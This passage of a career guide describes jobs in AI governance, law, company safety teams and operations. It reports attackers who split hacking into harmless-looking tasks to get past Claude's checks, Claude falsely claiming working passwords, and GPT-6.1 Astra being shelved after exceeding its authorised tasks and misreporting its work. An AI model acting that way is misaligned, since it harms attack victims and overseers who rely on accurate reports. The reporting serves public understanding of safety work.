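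Politics probably mattered more than research in the final months. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, faced scrutiny over its links to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that US authorities were investigating for alleged smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the bill's momentum to these events.

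The research was most useful for answering the industry's objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). A legislator who can cite a published design and a cost estimate can better challenge such objections. But the bill doesn't require the method IAPS recommended, and Infobae reports that companies could also comply through inspections or sworn statements.

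### Working at a think tank

A think-tank paper has to reach an official before a decision, so it's usually shorter than an academic paper and ends with a recommendation. When the White House released its AI Action Plan, IAPS published a quick analysis and held an expert panel the next day. Academic papers mainly have to persuade other specialists, and peer review can take a year or more.

Much of a think tank's work is never published. GovAI (2026) describes a closed discussion of Britain's role in international AI policy with 10 to 15 experts. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. GovAI also lends staff to the British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An analyst may therefore influence a decision but have nothing to show the next employer. Someone who wants credit for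 original ideas may be happier at a university.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on staff. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. In Duck of Minerva's *Long-form Writing for Policy Audiences*, a political scientist warns that think-tank staff constantly have to raise money and may avoid questions that funders don't like. An applicant can ask who pays for the team, when the grant ends and whether the funder has ever disagreed with a published conclusion.

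Junior analysts typically search for evidence, check claims, draft sections of papers and prepare notes for meetings. Senior analysts choose the questions and are responsible for the answers. At CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, research fellows lead projects, brief policymakers and manage analysts and assistants. When CSET advertised for a research lead, it asked senior-fellow applicants for at least five years in senior public service or ten years in the private sector. In 2025, IAPS offered researchers $60,000 to $110,000 and senior researchers $111,000 to $220,000.

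Smart Thinking's *How to transition from academia to think tanks* says that most think-tank jobs, even senior ones, combine research with management, administration, fundraising and public events. It adds that people in the early or middle stages of their careers find it much harder to return to academia than to leave it. Promotion can also be difficult. Syracuse University's *Think Tanks Field Guide* says that senior posts usually require a doctorate or deep expertise, and that junior staff often leave after two or three years.

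Many people try to enter the field through a fellowship, but nearly all are rejected. IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants in 2025. GovAI had 18,000 applications and hosted 81 fellows. Both rates are about one in 200. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. Like other fellowships' figures, this one doesn't show how many would have found such a job anyway.

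### Checking where a chip is

The proposal to track chips is a good example of technical AI governance because designing the whole system requires both engineering and policy expertise.

GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS notes that someone can also fake the signals for about $200, and a smuggler has a strong reason to do so.

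Timing a signal is harder to fake. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip answers a server in the city in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 km of the server, so it can't be in China. A round trip through fibre to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

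A slow reply is less informative. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 4,000 km away, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Officials would have to investigate before accusing the owner. The method also works badly near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there wouldn't rule out China.

Engineers must then consider how an owner might cheat. IAPS warns that private "dark fibre" cables, which avoid the usual delays, could make a distant chip seem closer if officials convert the signal's travel time into distance using ordinary internet speeds. Officials can prevent this by assuming the fastest possible signal, but that enlarges the area where the chip could be, so they need more servers. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also use it in a device near the server to impersonate the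 chip, so the key needs strong protection inside the chip.

Someone who understands export law can make the engineering easier. Locating a chip anywhere in the world is difficult, and IAPS thinks it needs more research, but export officials mainly need to know that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is much easier to establish. The policy specialist also has to decide how often to check, who runs the servers and what happens to an honest owner whose connection fails. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has few staff, so a system that produces thousands of false alarms could be worse than having no system.

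Location checks can't show what a chip is being used for. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet and train a model on them without moving them. Checking how people use chips would require more information from their owners, which raises stronger objections. One version of the Chip Security Act mentioned "workload verification methods". In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a technology trade association argued that reporting workloads to the US government would make foreign customers trust American products less. Critics also compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American proposal for encryption with a government back door.

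IAPS replies that its system would only let owners prove roughly where their chips are, without allowing invasive monitoring. That is a good answer for location checks, but it wouldn't apply to a system that reported what the chips were computing. A technical governance specialist has to make this difference clear, because a politician may hear "verification" and assume it covers both.

Companies may adopt a tool before the law requires it. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

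### Other outputs, and who produces them

Technical governance specialists also write standards. GovAI researchers proposed one called STREAM for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A regulator can't compare two companies' results if one company doesn't report how it chose the questions or marked the answers.

Other specialists develop ways to measure risk. In a study summarised by GovAI, Luca Righetti estimated what a model's biology test results might mean for the risk of an attack. He imagined AI that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In that case, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject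 experts and five people with strong forecasting records reached similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain. An official may still find a rough estimate more useful than a test score if the assumptions are easy to see and change.

The staff profiles on IAPS's *Compute Policy* page show how people enter this work. Grunewald was a programmer, and Onni Aarne, who specialises in location verification, has a master's degree in data science. Dave Banerjee studied computer science and then did four training programmes, including fellowships at IAPS and GovAI. Cassia King advised on policy at the Commerce Department, and Diego Duchi was head of AI policy at Britain's Treasury. The engineers learned policy through research and fellowships, while the former officials already knew how governments use such research.

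An engineer can start by testing a proposed rule, for example by building a small version of a verification tool and trying to defeat it. Someone with a policy background doesn't need to write the software, but should learn enough to ask what an attacker would do and how often the tool would fail. An engineer who wants to move to a think tank can also apply for the Horizon fellowship, which pays from $78,000 to over $190,000 a year, according to Horizon.

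### Four kinds of legal work

**Compliance** lawyers turn a law into procedures that a company's staff can follow. For export controls, they might decide which customers need extra checks and what records to keep. In November 2026, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to both the chief executive and the board. People without a law degree can do some of this work, particularly if they have been auditors or regulators.

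**Litigators** argue about who should pay when AI is blamed for harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Lawyers in such cases dispute what the company knew, whether it could have designed a safer product and whether the product caused the harm. Lawsuits can give companies a reason to make their products safer without a new AI law, but they usually begin after someone has been hurt. European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt product liability rules that cover software, including AI systems. These rules should make it easier for injured people to bring claims.

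**Legal researchers** study what the law allows and how it could change. They might ask whether an existing agency has the power to inspect an AI company, or draft a bill that would give it that power. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that does this research and answers requests from governments. In 2026 it advertised one-year Research Scholar posts at $100,000 to $140,000, or up to $175,000 for the senior grade. Applicants chose either US law and policy or EU law. Those who passed a short interview did a work test of about two hours.

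LawAI also has ten-week fellowships and long-term research jobs. Its academic fellowship paid $130,000 and was for people who wanted to become law professors in the United States. Former summer fellows have gone on to jobs at the US Commerce Department, Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and leading AI companies, according to LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*. The page gives no numbers, so applicants can't tell how common those jobs are.

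**In-house counsel** advise one organisation on a wide range of legal matters, including contracts, employment disputes and confidentiality agreements. GovAI recently hired its first listed general counsel as part of a larger operations team. At a frontier AI company, in-house lawyers may help decide whether the company publishes an evaluation or reports an incident. They can raise problems early, but they represent the company rather than the public.

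AI could reduce the routine work available to junior lawyers. In a randomised trial that GovAI summarises, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested, but the trial didn't measure hiring.

### Legal work under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. Lawyers have to decide how these general requirements apply to particular models.

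| What the Act requires | What the lawyer has to do |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model | Agree with engineers what to record, and protect trade secrets |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Check that data collection respects publishers' opt-outs |
| A public summary of the training data | Complete the Commission's template accurately |
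| A representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere | Draft the representative's mandate and make sure they have the records |
| For the most capable models, notice to the Commission | Decide when the two-week deadline starts and whether to contest the classification |
| For the most capable models, testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity | Compare the company's practices with the rules and document its reasons |
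| For the most capable models, reports of serious incidents | Decide what counts as serious and when the company knew about it |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, three times the threshold. The lawyer needs an engineer to supply these numbers and has to ask whether they leave out any later training.

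Incident reporting requires the same cooperation. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show compliance, gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If an engineer sees unusual traffic on Friday and confirms on Tuesday that someone copied the model's weights, the lawyer has to decide whether the company knew on Friday or only on Tuesday. The lawyer would do better to settle the procedure before an incident happens.

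Researchers outside the companies helped prepare these rules. GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft the Code as a vice-chair, and colleagues advised the Commission on which models the Act covers. GovAI planned more research in 2026 on how companies can comply with EU, California and New York law. LawAI warns applicants for its EU track that they can't hold another job at the same time, because governments may need answers at short notice.

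Few companies train models above the threshold, so few jobs will deal only with the strictest duties. Lawyers in private practice are more likely to combine work on those duties with copyright, privacy or ordinary product regulation. That mix also leaves them with other work if the rules change. New audit laws should create some further work.

### Qualifying and moving between countries

Legal research is often open to people who aren't licensed to practise. LawAI expects its best candidates to have a JD (the standard US law degree), another relevant graduate degree or a foreign equivalent, and its advertisement lists no requirement for bar admission. The University of Alabama also accepted a doctorate in a related field in place of a JD for a post in law and AI safety.

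Practising law is more restricted. American lawyers usually need a licence from each state where they practise, though many states let in-house counsel licensed elsewhere register without retaking the bar exam. In England and Wales, people can give most legal advice without a licence, but they generally need authorisation to conduct litigation or speak for a client in the higher courts. An EU citizen who qualifies in one member country can practise in another under their original title, and can usually join the local profession after three years. British lawyers lost that automatic right after Brexit.

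An American lawyer could write about the AI Act for a think tank, but an American licence alone wouldn't allow them to represent a company in the EU's courts. Before paying for another degree, a lawyer should decide whether they want to do research or practise law, and in which country.

### What employers say they need

There is very little public evidence on hiring needs in governance. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. The most comprehensive public account Zurek found was a 2023 post by Sam Clarke, who reported demand for people who can develop a new line of research. The new laws and institutions of the three years since could easily have changed that demand.

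Newer data that Zurek cites suggests a high need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Zurek doesn't claim that the first group is the scarcest in the field. The data is unpublished, so readers can't check who answered, how many employers took part or what they meant by technical skill.

The claim is still plausible, since the chip-tracking problem and much of the work under the AI Act need both kinds of knowledge. Zurek also found 15 to 20 governance fellowships, at least a few of which left places unfilled despite plenty of applications. The organisers may have struggled to find suitable candidates, or they may have set the standard too high. But an organisation can sometimes pair a programmer with a former official, as IAPS does, instead of finding both skills in one person, so applicants with only one of the two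 still have a chance.

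## Policy, trust-and-safety and deployment jobs in AI companies

Laws such as the EU AI Act leave many decisions to AI companies. Each company must decide what customers may do with its models, how to catch people who break the rules, and whether a new model is safe enough to release. The staff who work on these questions often have "policy" or "safety" in their titles, but they do very different jobs.

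### Four jobs with similar names

Staff in all four jobs might deal with hacking, for example, but they would ask different questions about it.

| Job | Main task | A question about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Dealing with governments | Should the company support a bill that makes it report AI-assisted attacks? |
| Product policy | Writing the rules for using a product | May a security tester ask the model to attack a client's system? |
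| Trust-and-safety enforcement and threat investigation | Finding and stopping people who break the rules | Is this customer really a security tester? |
| Preparedness or responsible scaling | Assessing severe risks and whether the safeguards are good enough for release | Can the company release a model that finds unknown flaws by itself? |

Public policy staff represent the company, so they may have to oppose a bill they would personally support. Product policy staff have to write rules that reviewers can apply consistently. A ban on all help with hacking would be easy to apply, but it would also deny help to security testers who find flaws before criminals do.

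Companies don't always separate these jobs, so it may be hard to tell from a job title what the work involves. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against violations and share what they learn with other safety teams.

### Investigating an AI-run espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic credits its Threat Intelligence team but doesn't list who did each part, so the other jobs named here are based on the usual division of work.

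**Detection engineers** build the classifiers and alerts that flag suspicious activity. In one case, attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split their attack into small tasks. Each task looked harmless by itself, so someone reviewing a single request would probably have approved it. The attackers were detected because they kept up the activity for so long.

**Threat investigators** then spent ten days working out how far the campaign went. They found about 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. They estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The investigators also used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Claude had sometimes told the attackers that it had working passwords when it didn't, so an investigator who trusted those claims could have overestimated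 the damage.

**Enforcement staff** banned accounts as investigators found them. An early ban limits the damage, but it warns the attackers, who may open new accounts before anyone understands the whole operation.

**Lawyers and public policy staff** typically handle the next step, notifying the victims and the authorities. The lawyers decide what information the company can share, and their policy colleagues often know whom to call.

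**Engineers and product policy staff** try to prevent misuse from recurring. After one such case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and used the case to inform its policies on cyber harm.

**Communications staff** help investigators explain their findings to the public. Anthropic published the report on 13 November, about two months after the discovery. A day later, it corrected its shorter summary, which had given the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the attack had involved thousands of requests, often several per second.

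Other security teams could do little to check these findings because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that they could look for in their own systems. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but readers had to take its word for most of the account.

Few cases get a full report of their own, so an investigator can expect to handle many smaller ones. The campaign's entry in Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, also lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, with labels for 37 groups.

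### The strain of enforcement work

Much of what enforcement staff deal with is distressing, and it can include child sexual abuse, threats of violence and conversations about suicide. There is little public evidence on how this affects employees of AI companies, and the best-known cases involve contractors. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said that the work had damaged their mental health. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers at one of OpenAI's contractors had labelled graphic descriptions of abuse for less than $2 an hour, and that some felt mentally scarred by it.

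Salaried staff at an AI company probably have better pay and support. Software can also handle many of the obvious cases, but it may leave people with the most serious and ambiguous ones. Before accepting a job, candidates may want to ask how many hours a week involve graphic material, whether staff can rotate to other work and what counselling the company offers.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

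The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved several kinds of staff over about a month.

The first step was to find out what the model could do. Evaluators run the tests, and preparedness staff compare the results with the thresholds in the company's policy on severe risks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

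This finding determined which safeguards Astra needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the lower "High" threshold, and during development as well for a Critical model. Security engineers isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted saved copies of it. Researchers trained it to resist jailbreaks. Other staff monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and set up an alignment test it had to pass before internal use. OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking features to a small group of trusted testers.

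OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Executives approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

OpenAI published a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Technical staff supply the results, and writers and lawyers help decide how to present them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's own tests and outsiders' attempts to break the model. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says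 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from the system cards for new models. Internal experts write the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some board members, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

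### How much say these staff have

OpenAI's safety advisers can only make recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power, as one of the two people who approve a Risk Report. Neither arrangement shows what happens when safety staff want to stop a profitable release.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that people in these jobs can have real influence. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according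 to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI announced the decision even though its annual developer conference was the next day.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it promised others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so commercial staff had their own reasons to hold it back. A bad safety result can evidently stop a release, but this case doesn't show that safety staff could overrule executives who wanted to go ahead.

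Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is evidence on the other side. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The new policy has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

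Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its models had approached some of the old thresholds without clearly passing them, particularly in biology, where even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. One company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

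Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

These are serious arguments, and Karnofsky is right that the old promise was weaker than many people assumed. But safety staff could cite a written promise when they objected to a release. Now they have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risks outweigh the benefits. Those two people also propose changes to the policy, and the board has to approve them. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy in less than five months.

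Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy gives employees some protection. They can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate. At least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer must be available to receive complaints. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

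Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving, though they then have no say in its later decisions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused some of its work in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems.

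Companies can also reorganise the teams that advise them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July. OpenAI denied this, saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin is concerned that no single team sees the whole picture. If so, new recruits may become experts in one risk without much influence over the final decision. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, so recruits may apply different rules from those they read about before joining.

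### Backgrounds that companies hire

Public policy teams want people who know how governments work. Chris Lehane, who became OpenAI's head of global affairs in 2024, had worked in Bill Clinton's White House. Product policy suits lawyers, people who have written rules for social media companies, and specialists in subjects such as child safety. Threat investigators often come from intelligence, cybersecurity or fraud prevention, but other backgrounds can work. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had been a journalist and had tracked online influence campaigns at Meta.

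Preparedness jobs are more technical. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness with a base salary of up to $555,000 and asked for experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the person would also need to turn research findings into practical controls. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on Anthropic's technical staff. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that before that he was a product manager working on synthetic data at Google DeepMind, and that he had also worked at Palantir.

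A later OpenAI advertisement sought a researcher to protect models from poisoned training data, develop tools to interpret their reasoning and track how much of the company's own research the models were automating. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reports that OpenAI wanted someone "tasteful and strategic". The outlet suggests this might mean raising hypothetical dangers without causing panic or being ignored, but it could also just mean the research taste that other safety teams want. Another OpenAI advertisement, described by Segye Ilbo, sought a researcher to develop safeguards against extreme threats by combining work on alignment, misuse and security.

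People without this technical experience usually find product policy or enforcement easier to enter. They can learn much of the work at an ordinary technology company, because social networks and payment firms also write rules, investigate accounts and handle appeals.

### Jobs explaining safety work to the public

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI advertised several jobs communicating its safety work. Marketing Brew reports that one, in the Intelligence and Investigations team, involved helping with threat reports and writing evidence-based accounts of what the safety work had achieved and what remained uncertain. Anthropic wanted a "head of GTM narrative" (GTM is short for "go-to-market") to tell business customers about the potential of safe AI. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sought a public affairs manager to prepare messages on subjects such as security and copyright. These advertisements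 suggest that demand is growing, but they are too few to show by how much.

It is fair to call the Anthropic and Cohere jobs public relations, since one supports sales and the other is openly in public affairs. The OpenAI job is harder to judge. Investigators often need help to explain a technical case accurately, and a good report can help other companies defend themselves. But someone whose job is to show the "impact" of safety work has an incentive to pick out the successes, and their employer controls what they can publish. Applicants can learn a lot by asking to see something the team has published that made the company look bad.

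## Operating, founding and funding organisations

A large AI company can have separate departments for recruiting, payroll and budgeting, while a nonprofit with 40 staff may have three or four people for all of this. Somebody also had to start the nonprofit, and somebody at a foundation had to decide to fund it.

### Four senior jobs

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes four kinds of senior job that AI safety organisations often struggle to fill.

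A chief operating officer (COO) helps the other leaders decide strategy, then builds the systems to carry it out, including reporting lines, hiring processes and pay. One expert compared the job to strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to implement the advice. In a small organisation, the COO may also run a hiring round or an event personally.

A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive, and tries to free up that person's time. Some attend most of the leader's meetings and handle their email. Others take over one area completely, such as managing a few employees or drafting public statements. Either way, they need to understand the leader's thinking well enough to make decisions on the leader's behalf.

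A recruiting lead both searches for candidates and assesses those who apply. 80,000 Hours (2026), which runs searches for other employers, found that roughly half the people those employers hired had never been in its database. It advertised a job improving the database, with a London salary of £112,000 to £130,000. A good recruiting lead also remembers strong runners-up and recommends them elsewhere.

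A programme manager designs a fellowship, a series of workshops or something similar, proposes what it should achieve and how to measure that, and then does the practical work of running it. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than good researchers, because fewer people want the job.

All four jobs bring less recognition than research, and people with the right experience can often earn more in business. The jobs also involve many mundane decisions, and sometimes administrative work that a senior person would delegate in a larger organisation.

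### Which operations jobs need context

People in the field call finance, payroll, tax and legal work "hard ops". This work doesn't require knowledge of AI safety, so organisations can hire from outside the field or pay a firm to do it. "Soft ops", which includes managing programmes and finding staff, usually requires knowledge of AI safety, its organisations and their aims. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that employers often have to fill these jobs from within the field. In a very small organisation, one person does both kinds of work, so nearly every operations job there requires some of this knowledge.

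Some operations decisions, such as budgeting, require more than specialist knowledge. A finance manager can calculate how long the money will last, but whether to spend it within two years or keep some for the fifth depends partly on how soon the organisation expects AI to become dangerous. A COO who didn't know this could write a budget that seems sensible but doesn't suit the organisation.

Employers disagree about how much context on AI safety a senior hire needs on the first day. 80,000 Hours argues that this context takes time to acquire and that busy staff are reluctant to teach it. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on questions of strategy. Many organisations therefore promote their own junior staff. Others who hire for these jobs think that an experienced manager can learn enough about AI safety in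 weeks, whereas good management takes years to learn. If they are right, employers have caused part of the shortage by rejecting people they could have trained.

### Growing from 40 to 80 staff

80,000 Hours knows of at least one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. The following example uses invented but realistic numbers to show what could go wrong.

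Suppose four of the original 40 people leave, so the organisation has to hire 44. For each job, staff spend five minutes on each of 200 applications and 45 minutes on each of 20 work tests, and two of them interview each of six finalists for an hour. That comes to about 44 hours per job and 1,900 hours in total, slightly more than one person works in a year. Without a recruiting lead, researchers and executives do most of this work. To save time, they may hire people they already know, which excludes most candidates.

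The new staff also need managers. If each manager has six people reporting to them, an organisation of 40 needs about seven managers, including the chief executive, and about 14 once it grows to 80. If it can't find the other seven, each existing manager will have about 11 people reporting to them. The obvious solution is to promote the best researchers, but they will then have less time for research, and some will accept out of duty.

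Informal coordination gets harder much faster than headcount grows. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 780 pairs among 40 people and 3,160 among 80. At 40, most people have a rough idea of what everyone else is doing. At 80, two teams might contact the same official in the same week without realising it, or a new hire might negotiate a much higher salary than a colleague in the same job. A COO tries to prevent such problems by setting pay bands and deciding who must be consulted on which decisions.

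A chief executive who used to approve every job offer, grant report and public statement now has about twice as many to approve, so decisions start to wait for days. A chief of staff could take over most of these approvals. A researcher used to run the organisation's fellowship for eight people in spare moments. It now has 20 fellows who need visas, housing and mentors, so it needs a programme manager.

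Mistakes also become more expensive as an organisation grows. At $150,000 per employee, including overheads, growing from 40 to 80 employees raises annual costs from $6 million to $12 million. The reserve needed to survive a grant that arrives three months late rises from $1.5 million to $3 million. A finance manager can foresee a shortfall, but the COO has to persuade the other leaders to slow hiring before they make offers the organisation can't afford.

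80,000 Hours is also growing. Koehler (2026) reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* that the organisation recently reached 50 staff and plans to hire more, and calls staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks.

### How scarce senior operators are

80,000 Hours bases its claim of a shortage on two surveys, one of its own and one by an unnamed grantmaker. It says organisations in both surveys struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, including COO, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. It doesn't give either survey's sample or questions.

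*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey of 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked them what sort of people their organisations would hire in the coming years, how candidates could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. In answer to the last question, respondents named people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

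Only the first of those is a senior operations job. Barnes doesn't report how many of the 38 mentioned each group or how many people didn't reply. He also tells readers they often don't need ten years of experience, an odd conclusion to draw from a shortage of senior staff. The grantmaker's survey appears to be unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it supports the claim better.

Other evidence points the same way but is also thin. Zurek interviewed five senior operations professionals and saw some unpublished data, and both suggested a shortage. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that the technical side of the field would benefit from more people who have managed and grown a team of 30 or more. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, leadership vacancies most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and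 research skills mattered little. The postings are good evidence of what employers ask for, but not of whether they find it. MATS describes its interviews with employers as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

Experienced managers who also know the field are probably scarce, since so many employers independently report a shortage. Nobody has shown that they are scarcer than, for example, senior researchers. The shortage doesn't help beginners much. Zurek has heard that many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

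### Fieldbuilding

Fieldbuilders bring people into AI safety and help them become useful, through student groups, conferences, career advice, courses and fellowships. Aaron Gertler of 80,000 Hours also counts grantmaking, research management and public communications as fieldbuilding. The work suits people who are good with others and know a little about most of the field. It offers quick promotion and a wide network, but employers outside AI safety may not understand what a fieldbuilder has done. People also generally find it easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than the reverse. Few programmes train people for it. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations in the field, estimate that fellowships outside research will train only about 300 people in 2026, far fewer than research fellowships will. When IAPS advertised for someone to help run its policy fellowship, only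 a few qualified people applied, although thousands wanted to be fellows.

Gertler argues that fieldbuilders can achieve more than they would by doing research themselves. His main example is BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff run introductory courses. It has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. He reasons that if the courses made each of these people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption. The figure of 1,000 is surprisingly close to the 2025 count for the whole field, about 1,100. BlueDot may be using a broader definition, or the field may have grown a lot since then.

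### How founders get started

Founders often start with a small project and the support of someone who already knows their work. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, and Apollo Research grew out of MATS.

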